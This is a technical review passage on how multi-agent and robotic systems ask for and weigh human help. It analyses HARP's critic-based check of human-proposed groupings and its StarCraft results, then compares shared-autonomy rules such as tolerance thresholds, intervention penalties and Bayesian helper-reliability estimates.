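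### Other ways to save attention

*When Should AI Agents Ask?* contrasts its approach with two earlier methods for sharing an operator among robots. Dahiya et al. (2022) treat the problem as a restless bandit, in which each robot's situation keeps changing whether or not the operator helps it. Under certain conditions, each robot can have its own score, called a Whittle index, and the operator helps the robot with the highest one. The index is the penalty on using the operator's attention that would make helping that robot and leaving it alone equally good. The example with tasks A, B and C doesn't rule out scoring robots separately, because the example depends on agents that can remove their own need for help by searching.

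In Costen et al. (2024), robots bid for help from one operator whose ability is unknown. The method weighs the immediate benefit of help against the value of learning how well the operator performs. This could be particularly useful with non-experts, since early requests would show whether later ones are worth making.

A person with limited time may also have to choose which member of a team to guide. Daull, Bellot and colleagues (2025), in *A Flexible Multi-Agent LLM-Human Framework for Fast Human Validated Tool Building*, address this for four language-model agents that respectively specify, write, check and store software tools. If intervention $i$ has a predicted benefit $S_i$ and takes time $t_i$, the best choice within a total time $T$ solves

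$$\max \sum_i S_i X_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i t_i X_i \le T$$

where $X_i$ is 1 if the person makes the intervention and 0 if not. With 20 minutes available, suppose that reviewing the specification is worth 9 and takes 12 minutes, reviewing the code is worth 8 and takes 10, and reviewing the check is worth 6 and takes 8. The person should review the specification and the check, for a total of 15. The sum treats the benefits as separate, although a corrected specification may make some work on the code unnecessary. In the system that the researchers built, people or simple rules decided when to intervene, so its trials don't test the formula.

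Liu and Wang tested their method of guiding a single agent in a simulated navigation task and the card game Hanabi. Teams with one guided agent outperformed teams in which every agent received guidance. They attribute this to the difficulty of giving several agents goals that don't conflict. But the guidance came from an extra reward during training, not from a person, and they had chosen the agent in advance. A deployed team would still have to work out which agent to guide.

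Software can also take over some of the interventions. In *UniIntervene*, Deng, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained a module to help a robot arm while it learned tasks such as folding a towel or inserting a memory chip. The module predicts how much closer each action will bring the arm to success and intervenes when progress has stalled over several steps. Unlike HARP, which a single spike is enough to trigger, it doesn't intervene after a brief setback such as adjusting a grip. When it does intervene, it finds a similar failure in its memory of past interventions and steers the arm towards a state from which that earlier attempt made progress.

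Across five tasks, the share of steps needing human intervention fell from 34.3% to 14.6%, and the average success rate after training rose from 81% to 88%. One person could supervise at most two arms at the first intervention rate and at most six at the second, provided the arms rarely needed help at the same time. This reduction in interventions came during training, when the arm could fail and try again. The module also depends on its memory of earlier failures, so it is likely to be least useful in situations new to every arm, which is when a deployed team most needs a person.

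## How proposed groupings are scored before use, and what the StarCraft trials found

When a HARP team asks for help, the person proposes a new grouping and an action for each agent. The proposal passes if the critic scores the new grouping above the current one. If not, the person gets feedback and can try again.

Hu and colleagues want this loop to teach the helper as well as block bad suggestions. They don't describe the feedback, which could be just a rejection or the two scores. The printed algorithm doesn't specify what the team does after each result or limit the number of tries. Presumably, an accepted grouping takes effect at once, along with the person's actions, and otherwise the agents carry on as before.

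### A grouping as a graph

To score a grouping, HARP treats each agent as a point in a graph. It links every pair of agents in the same group and no other pairs. Each point carries the hidden state of that agent's network, a list of numbers summarising what the agent has seen and done so far.

Suppose five marines form the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}. The graph is then a triangle joining marines 1, 2 and 3, and a separate line joining 4 and 5. If the person moves marine 3 to the second group, the line joins 1 and 2, and the triangle joins 3, 4 and 5. As matrices, with a 1 for every link and for each marine's link to itself, the two groupings are

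$$\hat{A}_{\text{current}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&1&0&0\\ 1&1&1&0&0\\ 0&0&0&1&1\\ 0&0&0&1&1 \end{pmatrix} \qquad \hat{A}_{\text{proposed}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1&1&0&0&0\\ 1&1&0&0&0\\ 0&0&1&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1&1\\ 0&0&1&1&1 \end{pmatrix}$$

A graph convolutional network then combines each agent's numbers with those of the agents it has links to. Each layer computes

$$H^{(l)} = \sigma\big(\hat{A}\, H^{(l-1)}\, W^{(l)}\big)$$

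Each row of $H$ holds one agent's numbers, $W$ holds learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. A final learned layer then produces a value for each group.

Multiplying by $\hat{A}$ adds up the hidden states of the marines in each group. If each hidden state were a single number, and the five marines had 2, 1, 3, 0 and 4, the totals would be 6 and 4 for the current groups and 3 and 7 for the proposed ones. Every marine in a group receives the same total, so with the formula as printed, a group's value depends only on its size and that total.

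Adding the agents' hidden states together can hide which marine is in danger. Suppose one number in the hidden state records health and another records whether the marine is at the front. A pair with a healthy marine (40) in front and a hurt one (10) behind has totals of 50 and 1. If the two swap places, the totals stay the same, although the hurt marine is now about to die. The critic can tell the two cases apart only if the agents' networks have also learned a number that combines health and position. The networks may well have learned one, since real hidden states contain many numbers, but the critic's own training doesn't change how it adds them up.

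### Why the order of the agents must not matter

An ordinary critic reads the agents' states as one long list, with separate weights for each position. For example, it might double the health of the first marine and add the health of the second. If two marines of the same type have 40 and 10 health, the critic outputs 90 when the healthier one is listed first and 60 when it is listed second, although the battle is the same. Five agents can be listed in 120 orders and ten in more than 3.6 million, and the network would have to learn from examples that all these orders describe the same situation.

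This flaw would also undermine the check in HARP. If the software listed the agents group by group, moving marine 3 to another group would change the order of the list, and the critic might accept the proposal for that reason alone. The score must therefore not depend on the order of agents within a group or the order of the groups. Adding up each group's members removes the effect of order within a group. The network treats every group alike, so a group's value doesn't depend on its place in the list.

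*PIC* (Liu, Yeh and Schwing, 2019) introduced the critic that HARP adapts and compared it with an ordinary critic in simple simulated worlds. In a navigation task, where scores closer to zero are better, the new critic's advantage grew with team size. Teams of three scored −356 with the new critic and −363 with the ordinary one, teams of six scored −3,383 and −3,943, and teams of 15 scored −1,999 and −6,490. Giving the ordinary critic additional, artificially varied training data improved its score for 15 agents only to −6,280. HARP's teams of five to ten agents fall within the range of sizes tested, but HARP also depends on the critic during deployment, whereas *PIC* used it only to train the agents.

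Unlike HARP's critic, the original takes both the agents' actions and their observations as input, and it links every agent with every other. Liu and colleagues tried other patterns of links and found that linking everyone worked best. HARP has to leave out the links between groups, because otherwise the grouping would not affect the score. The drawback is that its critic scores each group without direct information about the others. In the corridor battle, a couple of Zealots who lure the enemy away are useful only if the rest of the team makes good use of the time, but when the critic scores these decoys, its only information about the rest is what the decoys can see of them.

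### What the critic learns and what it leaves out

HARP trains the critic alongside the agents. For each group that the automatic method forms, the main network already estimates a group value $Q_g$. The critic learns to produce the same number by reducing

$$L = \sum_{g} \big(Q_g^{\text{critic}} - Q_g\big)^2$$

If the main network values two groups at 12 and 8 and the critic values them at 10 and 9, the loss is $4 + 1 = 5$. The critic also learns the errors in the main network's estimates, because it is trained to match them and not directly on battle outcomes. Its training covers only the groupings that the automatic method produces.

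This imitation is harder on some maps than others. Ellis and colleagues trained networks to reproduce the team values of finished QMIX teams. Even with all the information available, the error on 5m_vs_6m was 14% of the average value, compared with 1.8% on a map with two agents and 64 enemies. HARP's critic has a similar task, so its scores on 5m_vs_6m may be imprecise.

The critic produces a value for each group, but the acceptance rule compares a single number for each grouping. Hu and colleagues don't explain how they combine the group values into that number, and the choice of method can reverse the decision. Suppose the whole team is in one group valued at 12, and the person proposes two groups valued at 7 and 6. The proposal wins 13 to 12 if the software adds the values, but loses 12 to 6.5 if it averages them. The software could also pass the values through the mixer, as it does in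 training.

The larger omission is that the score ignores the actions the person orders, even though the team carries those out too. The critic's inputs are the hidden states and the grouping, so a proposal gets the same score whether the person orders marine 3 to retreat or to walk into the enemy.

The orders may be the only part of the help that changes the battle. In the printed algorithm, each agent's network computes its Q-values before the software loads the grouping, and the agent picks the action with the highest value. In GoMARL, Zang and colleagues similarly use the grouping to shape the agents' networks in training, but in play each network uses only its own agent's history. Unless HARP's software passes the new grouping to the agents in some way that Hu and colleagues don't mention, regrouping changes the next group variance and the next score to beat, but does not directly change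 what any agent does. The critic would then be checking the grouping but not the orders, which do affect the battle directly.

### How a person can beat the agents by their own score

A non-expert can propose a grouping that the agents' critic scores higher than their own, because the automatic method doesn't score every possible grouping. The team also uses the same learned grouping in every battle. That grouping may suit most situations from training and still score badly when two marines are nearly dead.

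The number of possible groupings grows quickly with team size. Five agents can be grouped in 52 ways, which can be counted by how many others share a group with agent 5. If nobody does, the other four can be grouped in 15 ways. With one companion, there are four choices of companion and five ways to group the remaining three agents, which makes 20. Two companions give $6 \times 2 = 12$ ways, three give 4, and all four give 1. The same method gives 203 groupings for the six Zealots in corridor, 4,140 for eight marines, 115,975 for the ten units in MMM, and about 52 trillion for twenty agents.

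A person can consider only a handful of these groupings. A computer could score them all, since a modern graphics card can easily handle 115,975 small graphs. For a much larger team, it could start from the current grouping, try moving each agent in turn, keep the best move and repeat.

Hu and colleagues report no trial in which the critic chose the grouping by itself, which is the most useful comparison missing from their work. If a team that chose its grouping using only the critic won as often as one with a human helper, the helper would be unnecessary. If it won no more often than a team that kept its learned grouping, either the critic's scores are a poor guide or the grouping has little effect on the battle. Under either explanation, the gain with human help would have to come mainly from something other than a higher-scoring grouping.

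### Results on the six maps

Hu and colleagues presented HARP at ICRA, a large robotics conference, in May 2025. They tested it on six maps of the original StarCraft benchmark and compared the same trained teams with and without a helper:

| Map | Sizes of learned groups | Wins without help | Wins with help | Return without help | Return with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8m | 5, 2, 1 | 96.0% | 100% | 19.8 | 20.0 |
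| MMM | one group | 100% | 100% | 20.3 | 20.1 |
| 5m_vs_6m | one group | 65.6% | 100% | 16.5 | 20.0 |
| 8m_vs_9m | one group | 90.6% | 100% | 19.3 | 20.0 |
| MMM2 | 5, 3, 2 | 93.7% | 100% | 19.3 | 20.1 |
| corridor | 3, 2, 1 | 93.7% | 100% | 19.8 | 20.2 |

(For MMM, the published list of learned groups names only six of the ten agents, which is probably a misprint.)

Hu and colleagues correctly report an average gain of 10 percentage points, but 57% of the total gain comes from one map, 5m_vs_6m. The average gain on the other five maps is 5 points, and no improvement was possible on MMM. The increase from about 65% to 100% happened on only one map, although the paper's conclusion attributes it to "some more challenging maps".

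Hu and colleagues don't report how many battles these win rates are based on or how much the rates varied between training runs. Five of the six rates without help match a whole number of wins out of 32, such as 21 for 65.6% and 30 for 93.7%. The standard procedure of Samvelyan and colleagues uses 32 test battles, and they also recommend doing five separate training runs and reporting the median. If the teams fought 32 battles with help and 32 without on each map, the unassisted teams lost only two battles on MMM2 and two on corridor. Even if help made no difference, both losses on a map would fall on the unassisted side about a quarter of the time. With three losses, as on 8m_vs_9m, all three would fall on that side 12% of the time.

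The evidence from these maps is stronger if the helped teams fought more battles. To measure how often the agents asked for help, the researchers ran 155 battles on each map, in five sets of 31. If the teams won all of them, the chance that both losses would fall among the 32 unassisted battles is 3%. On 5m_vs_6m the sample size hardly matters, because even with 32 battles on each side, eleven losses without help and none with it would occur by chance less than once in 5,000 times.

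### What the returns add

The returns show how close the lost battles were. *Shapley Machine* (2025) explains that a team in this benchmark earns one point per unit of damage it inflicts, plus 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning, and that the software then scales the total to a maximum of 20. On 5m_vs_6m, the six enemy marines have 45 health each, so a perfect battle earns $270 + 60 + 200 = 530$ points before scaling. The winning bonus accounts for about 7.5 of the 20, so a losing team can score at most 12.5.

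If each win on 5m_vs_6m earned 20 points, the unassisted team must have averaged about 9.8 in its losses to reach an overall average of 16.5. That is more than three quarters of the points available for damage and kills, so small improvements, such as keeping one wounded marine alive for a few more shots, could turn many of these losses into wins. This makes the jump to 100% more plausible than it looks from the win rates alone, but a fairly simple aid might also have achieved much of it.

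The slight fall in return on MMM, from 20.3 to 20.1, probably doesn't mean that help did harm, since the team won every battle with or without it. The enemy on that map has a Medivac, and a team can exceed the nominal maximum return by damaging healed units again. A lower return may simply mean that the enemy healed less, so small differences in return are a poor measure of how well a team fights once it wins every battle.

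### How often the agents asked

The agents asked for help on less than 25% of steps on every map, including 2.61% on 8m and around 20% on 5m_vs_6m and 8m_vs_9m. If the group variance only fluctuated at random, a ten-value queue would produce requests on 1 step in 11, or about 9%. The rate was about twice that on the two harder maps and well below it on 8m. If the queue starts each battle empty, the agents can't ask until it fills, but in a 25-step battle this would lower the expected rate only to about 5.5%, still about twice the rate on 8m. The group variance on 8m therefore probably tended to fall during battles.

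Hu and colleagues point out that the agents asked for help more on the maps they handled badly. The request rate was higher on the two harder maps than on the easiest one, but it didn't reflect how much help the team needed on each of the two. Without help, the team lost 34% of its battles on 5m_vs_6m and only 9% on 8m_vs_9m, yet it asked about equally often on both.

A rate of 20% is also a lot of human control. In a 30-step battle, the helpers would intervene six times, each time giving a new grouping and orders for up to five or eight marines. Over 155 battles, they would have intervened more than 900 times on a single map. Hu and colleagues don't report how long each answer took, so it's unclear whether this counts as limited guidance.

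### What produced the gain

HARP beat two other grouping methods, VAST and GACG, on every map, but neither of those had a human helper. VAST adds up the values of agents within each group, and its designer has to set the number of groups in advance. GACG, from *Group-Aware Coordination Graph for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), creates new links between agents at every step, which they use to exchange information.

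On 5m_vs_6m, VAST won 71.2% of battles and GACG won 53.1%, so without a helper HARP's team did worse than VAST's on that map. On MMM2, VAST won 43.7% and GACG won 48.7%, and neither won any battles on corridor. HARP's team won 93.7% on both MMM2 and corridor before anyone helped it, so its large lead on those two maps comes mostly from better training, and human help accounts for only the last 6 points.

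HARP's trials also leave out some strong competitors, including GoMARL and a carefully tuned version of QMIX, which Zang and colleagues found performed about equally well on corridor and 8m_vs_9m. Ellis and colleagues noted that by 2022 other researchers had reported near-perfect win rates on most of the benchmark's maps without human help.

Hu and colleagues argue that help mattered so much on 5m_vs_6m because the automatic method had learned to put all five marines in one group, leaving the team without a clear division of labour. They also suggest that larger teams are better at grouping, which would explain why the unassisted team did much better on 8m_vs_9m. But the automatic method put all eight marines in one group on that map too, so the grouping can't explain the difference. The odds are a simpler explanation, because the enemy outnumbers the team by 20% on 5m_vs_6m but by only 12.5%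 on 8m_vs_9m.

With human help, the marines on 5m_vs_6m gathered into separate groups at certain moments. Those with more health moved to the front, and those with less fell back. A person can produce this sensible tactic directly by ordering a wounded marine to retreat. The change in grouping may have mainly helped the person think about the battle, while the orders produced the tactic.

The single group also casts doubt on whether the critic could evaluate the proposals on this map. If HARP, like GoMARL, starts with all agents in one group and never moves an agent back, a team that finishes in one group most likely never split. The critic would then have been trained only on sums of five hidden states, and every split a person proposed would have required it to score groups of a size not in its training.

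On maps where the team learned to split, the groups seem to have had real roles. In MMM2, one group protected the Medivac and another drew enemy fire. The third, a pair of Marines, switched between the two jobs and helped with protection when the first group lost members. In corridor, one group lured most of the Zerglings away while the other two dealt with the rest. Both teams were training without human help, so these examples support the automatic grouping method more than the idea of regrouping by hand.

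A few further trials on 5m_vs_6m could separate the possible causes:

| Trial | Question it would answer |
|---|---|
| The team carries out the person's actions but keeps its own grouping | Are the orders enough? |
| The team adopts the person's grouping but chooses its own actions | Does regrouping help by itself? |
| The team accepts every proposal | Does the critic's check improve the results? |
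| The critic picks the best of all 52 groupings | Is a person needed to choose the grouping? |
| The team asks equally often, but at random times | Does the group variance pick good moments? |
| A program with the same screen information pulls back wounded marines | Does the help require human judgement? |

Hu and colleagues report none of these. A program that can see the whole battlefield would not necessarily do well. Samvelyan and colleagues tested a scripted player that could see every enemy and always attacked the closest one with the whole team, and it performed relatively poorly across the benchmark. But that player had to fight whole battles by itself, which is harder than only assisting a trained team.

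The trials also provide little evidence about non-experts. Hu and colleagues don't state how many people helped, how well they knew StarCraft, whether they were members of the research team, or how many of their proposals the critic accepted. If it accepted nearly all of them, the helpers may have been good enough to need no check, or the check may have been too lax to matter. If it rejected many, the perfect win rates would be better evidence that the method works with unreliable advice. Acceptance rates over time could also help test the claim that helpers learn from the feedback, since their proposals should pass more often as they gain experience.

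### A harder benchmark

No independent replication of HARP's results appears to have been published. The StarCraft benchmark has a revised version, SMACv2, which would be a harder test of HARP's approach.

SMACv2 draws its random armies from three unit types, each with a fixed probability. Some battles place the two sides opposite each other, and others surround the agents with enemies. Most units also have their true sight and attack ranges instead of the original's fixed ranges. Agents that can't observe the battle did well on many of the old maps but failed on all the new ones. Standard methods won very few battles when outnumbered, especially with 20 units against 23.

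These changes create a problem for HARP's learned groupings, which assign agents by number. In MMM2, agents 3 and 1 are always paired, which can work because each number always stands for the same unit. In SMACv2, agent 3 may be a healer in one battle and a rifleman in the next, so a fixed grouping by number would often put the wrong units together. A person would then have more opportunity to improve on the grouping, and the critic would need to recognise different types of unit. Liu and colleagues label each agent's data with its type, whereas HARP's critic has to infer the type from the hidden state.

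SMACv2 also has an optional mode that hides information. The first agent to spot an enemy can always see it when it's in range, but the others may never see it, even when it's close. Ellis and colleagues tested teams of six against five enemies in this mode. The teams came close to winning consistently in some cases when every agent could see the enemies in its range, but struggled to achieve even modest results when only the first to spot an enemy could see it. A person who can see the whole battlefield could supply the information these agents lack. So far, researchers have mostly used SMACv2 for other purposes. *SPECTra* (2025), for example, tests networks that ignore the order of the agents, but lets every agent see the enemies within its range.

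Even SMACv2 uses the same probabilities in training and testing, so its test battles differ from the training battles only in their details. To test help in situations that training did not cover, researchers would also have to change something at deployment, such as the enemy's strategy.

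## Other rules for weighing a person's suggestion

Suppose a robot is looking for a missing person in a building. It values searching the left wing at 5, searching the right wing at 4 and waiting at 3. A remote helper suggests searching the right wing. If the robot accepts only actions that it values above its own choice, it will reject this suggestion and any other, because it already picks the action it values most. HARP avoids this problem because people propose groupings, and the team's current grouping may not be the one its critic scores highest. For single actions, an agent needs another way to decide when to follow advice that looks worse than its own plan.

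### Accepting anything close to the best

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, let the person decide as long as the suggestion isn't much worse than the best action. Their agent first subtracts the value of the worst action from all the values, which turns 5, 4 and 3 into 2, 1 and 0. It then allows every action that satisfies

$$Q(s,a) - Q_{\min} \ge (1-\alpha)\,(Q_{\max} - Q_{\min})$$

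The tolerance $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At a tolerance of 0.5 the cut-off is 1, so the robot may search the right wing. At 0.4 the cut-off is 1.2, so it may search only the left wing. An agent with a tolerance of 0 always takes its own best action, and one with a tolerance of 1 always follows the suggestion.

The agent takes the allowed action most similar to the suggestion. In the video game Lunar Lander, each action combines a steering command with turning the main engine on or off. If a player steers left with the engine off and the agent rates that action too low to allow, it can steer left with the engine on instead. A team could keep part of a joint suggestion in the same way. If a person gives orders to five marines and one order is disastrous, the software could change that order and keep the other four.

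Without the subtraction, values of 105, 104 and 103 would all pass at a tolerance of 0.5, and if every value were negative, even the best action would fail. But the subtraction also makes the rule depend on the worst action available, so one catastrophic option makes the agent much more lenient about the others. If the robot could drive down a stairwell, an action with a value of −95, the other three values would become 100, 99 and 98, and a tolerance of 0.02 would allow all three.

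Twelve people tested the method on Lunar Lander, where the player can see the landing site but the agent can't. Each played 30 rounds alone and 30 with the agent, at a tolerance of 0.6. When a player pressed no keys, the agent took its own best action. All twelve landed more often and crashed less often with the agent's help. The agent alone landed less often than the agent and a player together, but it also crashed less often.

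Four more people flew a real quadrotor, which they had to land on a pad with its camera facing a chosen object. The agent could find the pad but had no information about which object the person had chosen. People again did better with the agent than alone. But in this test the tolerance was 1 whenever someone pressed a key, so the agent never rejected a suggestion. The result shows that people and agents can combine different information, but not that the tolerance rule filters out bad advice.

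The right tolerance depends on the person. In simulation, a value of about 0.5 worked best for players who reacted slowly or sometimes pressed the wrong key. For a player who only steered towards the landing site and ignored gravity, the best tolerance was 0, which meant the agent always took its own best action. The player's commands still helped because the agent's network received them as input and had learned during training what they revealed about the site's location. A suggestion can therefore be useful as information even when following it would be a mistake. HARP's agents train without people, so they cannot learn what a person's suggestions reveal.

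### Limiting how often the agent overrules people

*On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy* (Tan, Koleczek and colleagues, 2021) limits how often the agent may overrule the person. One version allows the agent a fixed number of interventions per game, after which it has to accept all of the person's actions. Another deducts a penalty from the agent's reward for each intervention. The search robot estimates that overruling the helper gains 1, so it would overrule the helper only if the penalty were below 1. In a third version, the software adjusts the penalty during training to keep interventions near a target, such as 10% of steps.

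In tests with simulated players, the fixed penalty usually achieved the best return with the fewest interventions, and it outperformed the tolerance rule in almost every comparison. In *Super Mario Bros.*, it came close to the best possible return while overruling 21% of the player's actions. The budget version did about as well as the tolerance rule with three of the four Lunar Lander players. It did very badly with the slow-reacting player because those games lasted longer and needed a larger budget.

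Tan and colleagues want to preserve the player's sense of control, which matters less to a team that calls a helper in an emergency. A budget for overriding suggestions could also be dangerous with a non-expert, because once the agents had used it up, they would have to carry out even the worst suggestion.

In *Shared Autonomy with IDA*, McMahan, Peng and colleagues (2024) argue that a fixed tolerance gives the same level of assistance throughout a task, although the need for it varies, and that penalizing every intervention discourages useful ones. Their agent overrules the person only if its own action is better for every goal the person might have. Suppose two people are missing and the robot doesn't know which one the helper wants to reach first. If the helper suggests the right wing, and that is the better choice for reaching at least one of them, the robot follows the suggestion. Eight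 people tried the method on Lunar Lander. It improved their performance, and they preferred it both to playing alone and to an assistant that was always active.

This rule would not help HARP's marines, whose only goal is to win the battle. With a single known goal, the agent overrules the person whenever it values its own action more highly, so it again rejects every suggestion that differs from its own choice. Allowing for unknown goals helps when the agent may have misunderstood what the person wants, but not when it has misjudged the situation.

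### Suggestions as evidence

In the rules so far, a suggestion mainly affects which action the agent takes. Asmar and Kochenderfer (2025), in *Learning to Trust*, treat it as an observation, much like a sensor reading, that carries information about both the hidden situation and the helper's reliability. They assume that in state $s$, a helper suggests action $\sigma$ with probability

$$p(\sigma \mid s, \lambda) = \frac{e^{\lambda Q(s,\sigma)}}{\sum_a e^{\lambda Q(s,a)}}$$

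The number $\lambda$ measures the helper's reliability. A helper with a reliability of 0 picks at random. If the true values of three actions are 5, 4 and 3, a helper with a reliability of 1 suggests the best action 67% of the time, the next best 24% and the worst 9%. At a reliability of 5, the helper almost always suggests the best action. The agent doesn't know $\lambda$, so it assigns probabilities to several possible values of $\lambda$ and updates those probabilities with Bayes' rule after every suggestion.

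Suppose the search robot considers reliabilities of 0, 1 and 5 equally likely and is certain that its own values are correct. The suggestion to search the right wing changes its beliefs as follows:

| Reliability | Belief before | Chance that such a helper suggests the right wing | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33.3% | 57% |
| 1 | 33% | 24.5% | 42% |
| 5 | 33% | 0.7% | 1% |

The robot concludes that the helper is unreliable and searches the left wing anyway.

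The result is very different if the robot allows that it may be wrong about where the missing person is. Suppose searching the correct wing is worth 7 and searching the other is worth 2. The robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the person is in the left wing, so searching the left wing is still worth $0.6 \times 7 + 0.4 \times 2 = 5$ and searching the right wing is worth 4. But a reliable helper who knows where the person is would suggest the right wing only if the person were there. The suggestion therefore raises the probability that the person is in the right wing from 40% to 82%. Searching the right wing is now worth 6.1 and searching the left wing 2.9, so the robot follows the advice.

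The robot also ends up trusting the helper more. The probability it assigns to a reliability of 5 rises slightly, to 35%, instead of dropping to 1%. The probability that the helper was guessing at random then falls to 14% if the robot finds the missing person in the right wing, or rises to 98% if it finds them in the left wing.

An agent that is surer of its own estimates therefore counts a disagreement more heavily against the helper. If HARP's software judged helpers by its critic's scores and treated those scores as certain, it would count every disagreement against the helper, even when the scores were wrong.

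Asmar and Kochenderfer tested the method in Tag, a game in which an agent hunts a moving target on a grid without knowing exactly where it is. The agent received a suggestion at every step and considered five possible reliabilities from 0 to 10. Returns closer to zero are better:

| Agent | Poor helper (reliability 1) | Good helper (reliability 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Gets no advice | −10.7 | −10.7 |
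| Follows every suggestion | −13.7 | −3.3 |
| Assumes a reliability of 5 | −9.7 | −2.8 |
| Learns the reliability | −8.0 | −2.8 |

Obeying every suggestion from the poor helper was worse than having no advice, but an agent that weighed the same suggestions properly benefited from them and did as well as an agent that knew the helper's true reliability from the start. Too much trust did more damage in RockSample, a game about collecting valuable rocks. In one version, an agent that assumed a reliability of 5 earned a return of 15.0 with the poor helper, compared with 21.6 without advice and 23.6 when it learned the reliability.

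Helpers can also get worse during a shift, for example through fatigue. Asmar and Kochenderfer therefore tried an agent that assumed a 5% chance at each step that the helper's reliability had changed. It adapted faster when the helper deteriorated, but without new suggestions, its beliefs about reliability drifted back to nearly equal probabilities in about 33 steps, roughly the length of one game of Tag.

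Like a fixed variance threshold, the reliability scale depends on the size of the rewards. If every reward doubled, the same helper's reliability would halve, so designers have to choose the range of possible reliability values separately for each task.

*Assistron* (Song, Fu et al., 2026) applies a related idea with real users. Its robot arm treats a joystick command as a noisy measurement of the movement the person wants, and a noise setting determines how far the command shifts the arm's own plan. This setting serves as the reliability estimate, but the arm doesn't learn it from the quality of the person's commands.

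### Paying for an answer

In a second set of trials, the agent received a suggestion only if it asked. Asking counts as an action, so in Tag the agent stands still for a step while the target keeps moving. Designers can also penalize each request or limit the number of requests. If there is a limit, the state includes the number of requests left, so the agent can plan when to use them.

When the helper answered at random, the agent that learned the helper's reliability soon almost stopped asking, averaging 0.33 requests per game. It made about three requests per game with the most reliable helper. An agent that assumed a reliability of 5 asked the random helper 21.6 times per game, and its return fell to −15.0.

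The learning agent still loses a little return while finding out that a helper is bad. Its return was −11.28 with the random helper and −11.01 with the poor one, compared with −10.77 without any advice. The same poor helper had raised the return by 2.7 when suggestions came at every step with no penalty. So even if an acceptance rule makes good use of poor advice, that doesn't make the advice worth asking for.

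An agent can also be too cautious to discover a good helper. In a version of RockSample where each request reduced the agent's reward by 1, the learning agent never asked anyone, not even the most reliable helper, because its starting beliefs led it to expect that advice wouldn't be worth the penalty. An agent that assumed a reliability of 5 asked this helper 2.65 times per game and earned a reward of 11.8, compared with 10.2 without advice. A few practice questions without a penalty before deployment might have corrected the learning agent's starting beliefs.

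All the helpers in these trials were computer programs, and most chose their suggestions with the same formula that the agent used to judge them. That makes the agent's task easier than it would be with people. One program instead gave a direction only when the target was near certain walls and the agent was not. The learning agent still improved its return to about −7.4, so the method can work despite some mismatch between the agent's formula and the helper's behavior. Real people may make mistakes that neither kind of program makes, such as confidently repeating the same wrong belief.

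### What deployed teams could borrow from training methods

Ganapathi Subramanian, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Advisor Q-Learning*, evaluate an adviser before a team starts to learn from it. Their algorithm, ADMIRAL-AE, plays practice games in which the agents take some of the adviser's actions. It learns the return to expect if every agent follows the adviser from the next step onwards:

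$$Q(s,\mathbf{u}) \leftarrow (1-\eta)\,Q(s,\mathbf{u}) + \eta\,\big[r + \gamma\, Q_{\text{adviser}}(s')\big]$$

Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, and $Q_{\text{adviser}}(s')$ is the value of the next state $s'$ when all the agents do what the adviser recommends. The researchers then compare $C$, the total reward earned in these games, with the total under a random adviser and the highest possible total:

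$$\text{trust} = \frac{C - C_{\text{random}}}{C_{\max} - C_{\text{random}}}$$

In one test, two agents had to coordinate to reach a goal in a small maze without falling into pits. The maximum reward was 3,800, and a random adviser earned 930. The best adviser earned 3,560, for a trust score of 0.92, which the researchers rounded up to 1. Two weaker advisers earned 1,700 and 1,030, and received scores of 0.3 and 0.1. When the real training begins, the score becomes the probability that an agent follows the adviser at each step. This probability falls to zero over the course of training, so the finished agents don't use the adviser.

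A company could still use the evaluation for deployment by testing its helpers in a simulator and giving each one a starting level of trust. The agents then wouldn't have to use real requests to find out who is reliable. But ADMIRAL-AE played 2,000 games with each adviser in the maze, which would be a lot of work for a person. Artificial helpers modelled on novices and experts, like those in the tunnel exploration trials, could play that many games, but their scores would describe a typical novice or expert rather than the individual on duty.

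A single score also doesn't depend on what the adviser suggests. With a trust of 0.3, the search robot would go to the right wing 30% of the time whether its estimated value for that action was 4 or −95. An adviser who gives good advice on average may also give poor advice in the unusual situations where a deployed team needs help. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues cite a standard wildfire simulator that performs poorly in extreme downslope winds. Their algorithm learns a separate value for each state, so a team could base its trust on those values instead, provided the practice games included similar situations.

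M³HF, the method that Wang and colleagues used to train salad-making teams, adjusts the weight of advice according to its results. It raises the newest comment's weight if the team's score on the original task improves, and lowers the weight of a comment that doesn't help. The starting weight for new comments shrinks as comments accumulate, and the weights of older ones fade.

On one difficult recipe, the full method earned an average return of 102.7. The return fell to 68.7 without the adjustment for results, and to 45.3 when the researchers also removed the language model that interprets the comments. They also prove that, under certain assumptions about how well the agents learn, the gains from helpful comments add up while bad comments cause no more than a single limited loss.

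The weight adjustment compares the team's scores before and after each comment, not with and without it. Teams usually improve during training anyway, so a useless comment can gain weight from progress it didn't cause.

A deployed team can't retrain after a comment, but its software could record how tasks turn out after each helper's suggestions and adjust its trust in that helper. A person could then earn trust by being right when the agents' own estimates were wrong. However, the software would need to track many tasks and compare them with similar tasks done without help. HARP's team won 91% of its battles on 8m_vs_9m without help, so the software would learn almost nothing about a helper from one more win.

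### Asking the expert to explain

When a helper suggests the right wing without giving a reason, the search robot has to infer that the missing person may be there. If the robot could ask why the helper chose that wing, it might learn this directly.

*Requesting Expert Reasoning* (Wang, He and Lu, 2026) describes a language-model agent that plays the video game Minecraft and asks for help only after more than three failed attempts at a problem. A second language model then questions a human expert, asks about missing details if necessary, and turns the answers into a plan. For example, if the agent has been wandering on the surface looking for stone, the expert might explain that it should dig down. The researchers trained the second model on general questions that require several pieces of information, without any Minecraft data.

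Ten experienced players each helped with 15 tasks. On the hard ones, the agent alone succeeded 10% of the time. When the player read a log of its actions and the agent used their advice directly, it succeeded 68% of the time. With the dialogue and the rewritten plan, it succeeded 82% of the time, and the player's average time per task fell from 310 to 79 seconds.

The comparison changes both what the expert sees and how the agent uses the advice. Answering a specific question may be much quicker than reading a long log, even if the agent uses the answer word for word. A trial in which the agent asks questions but doesn't rewrite the answers would show how much each part contributes.

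The study also doesn't show how the agent would handle a non-expert. Rewriting can fill in a step an expert forgot to mention, but it doesn't check whether the advice is correct. The agent was ill-equipped to catch mistakes, since some of its own plans involved mining stone with bare hands.

### What each rule needs to know

The table compares how the rules would handle the suggestion to search the right wing:

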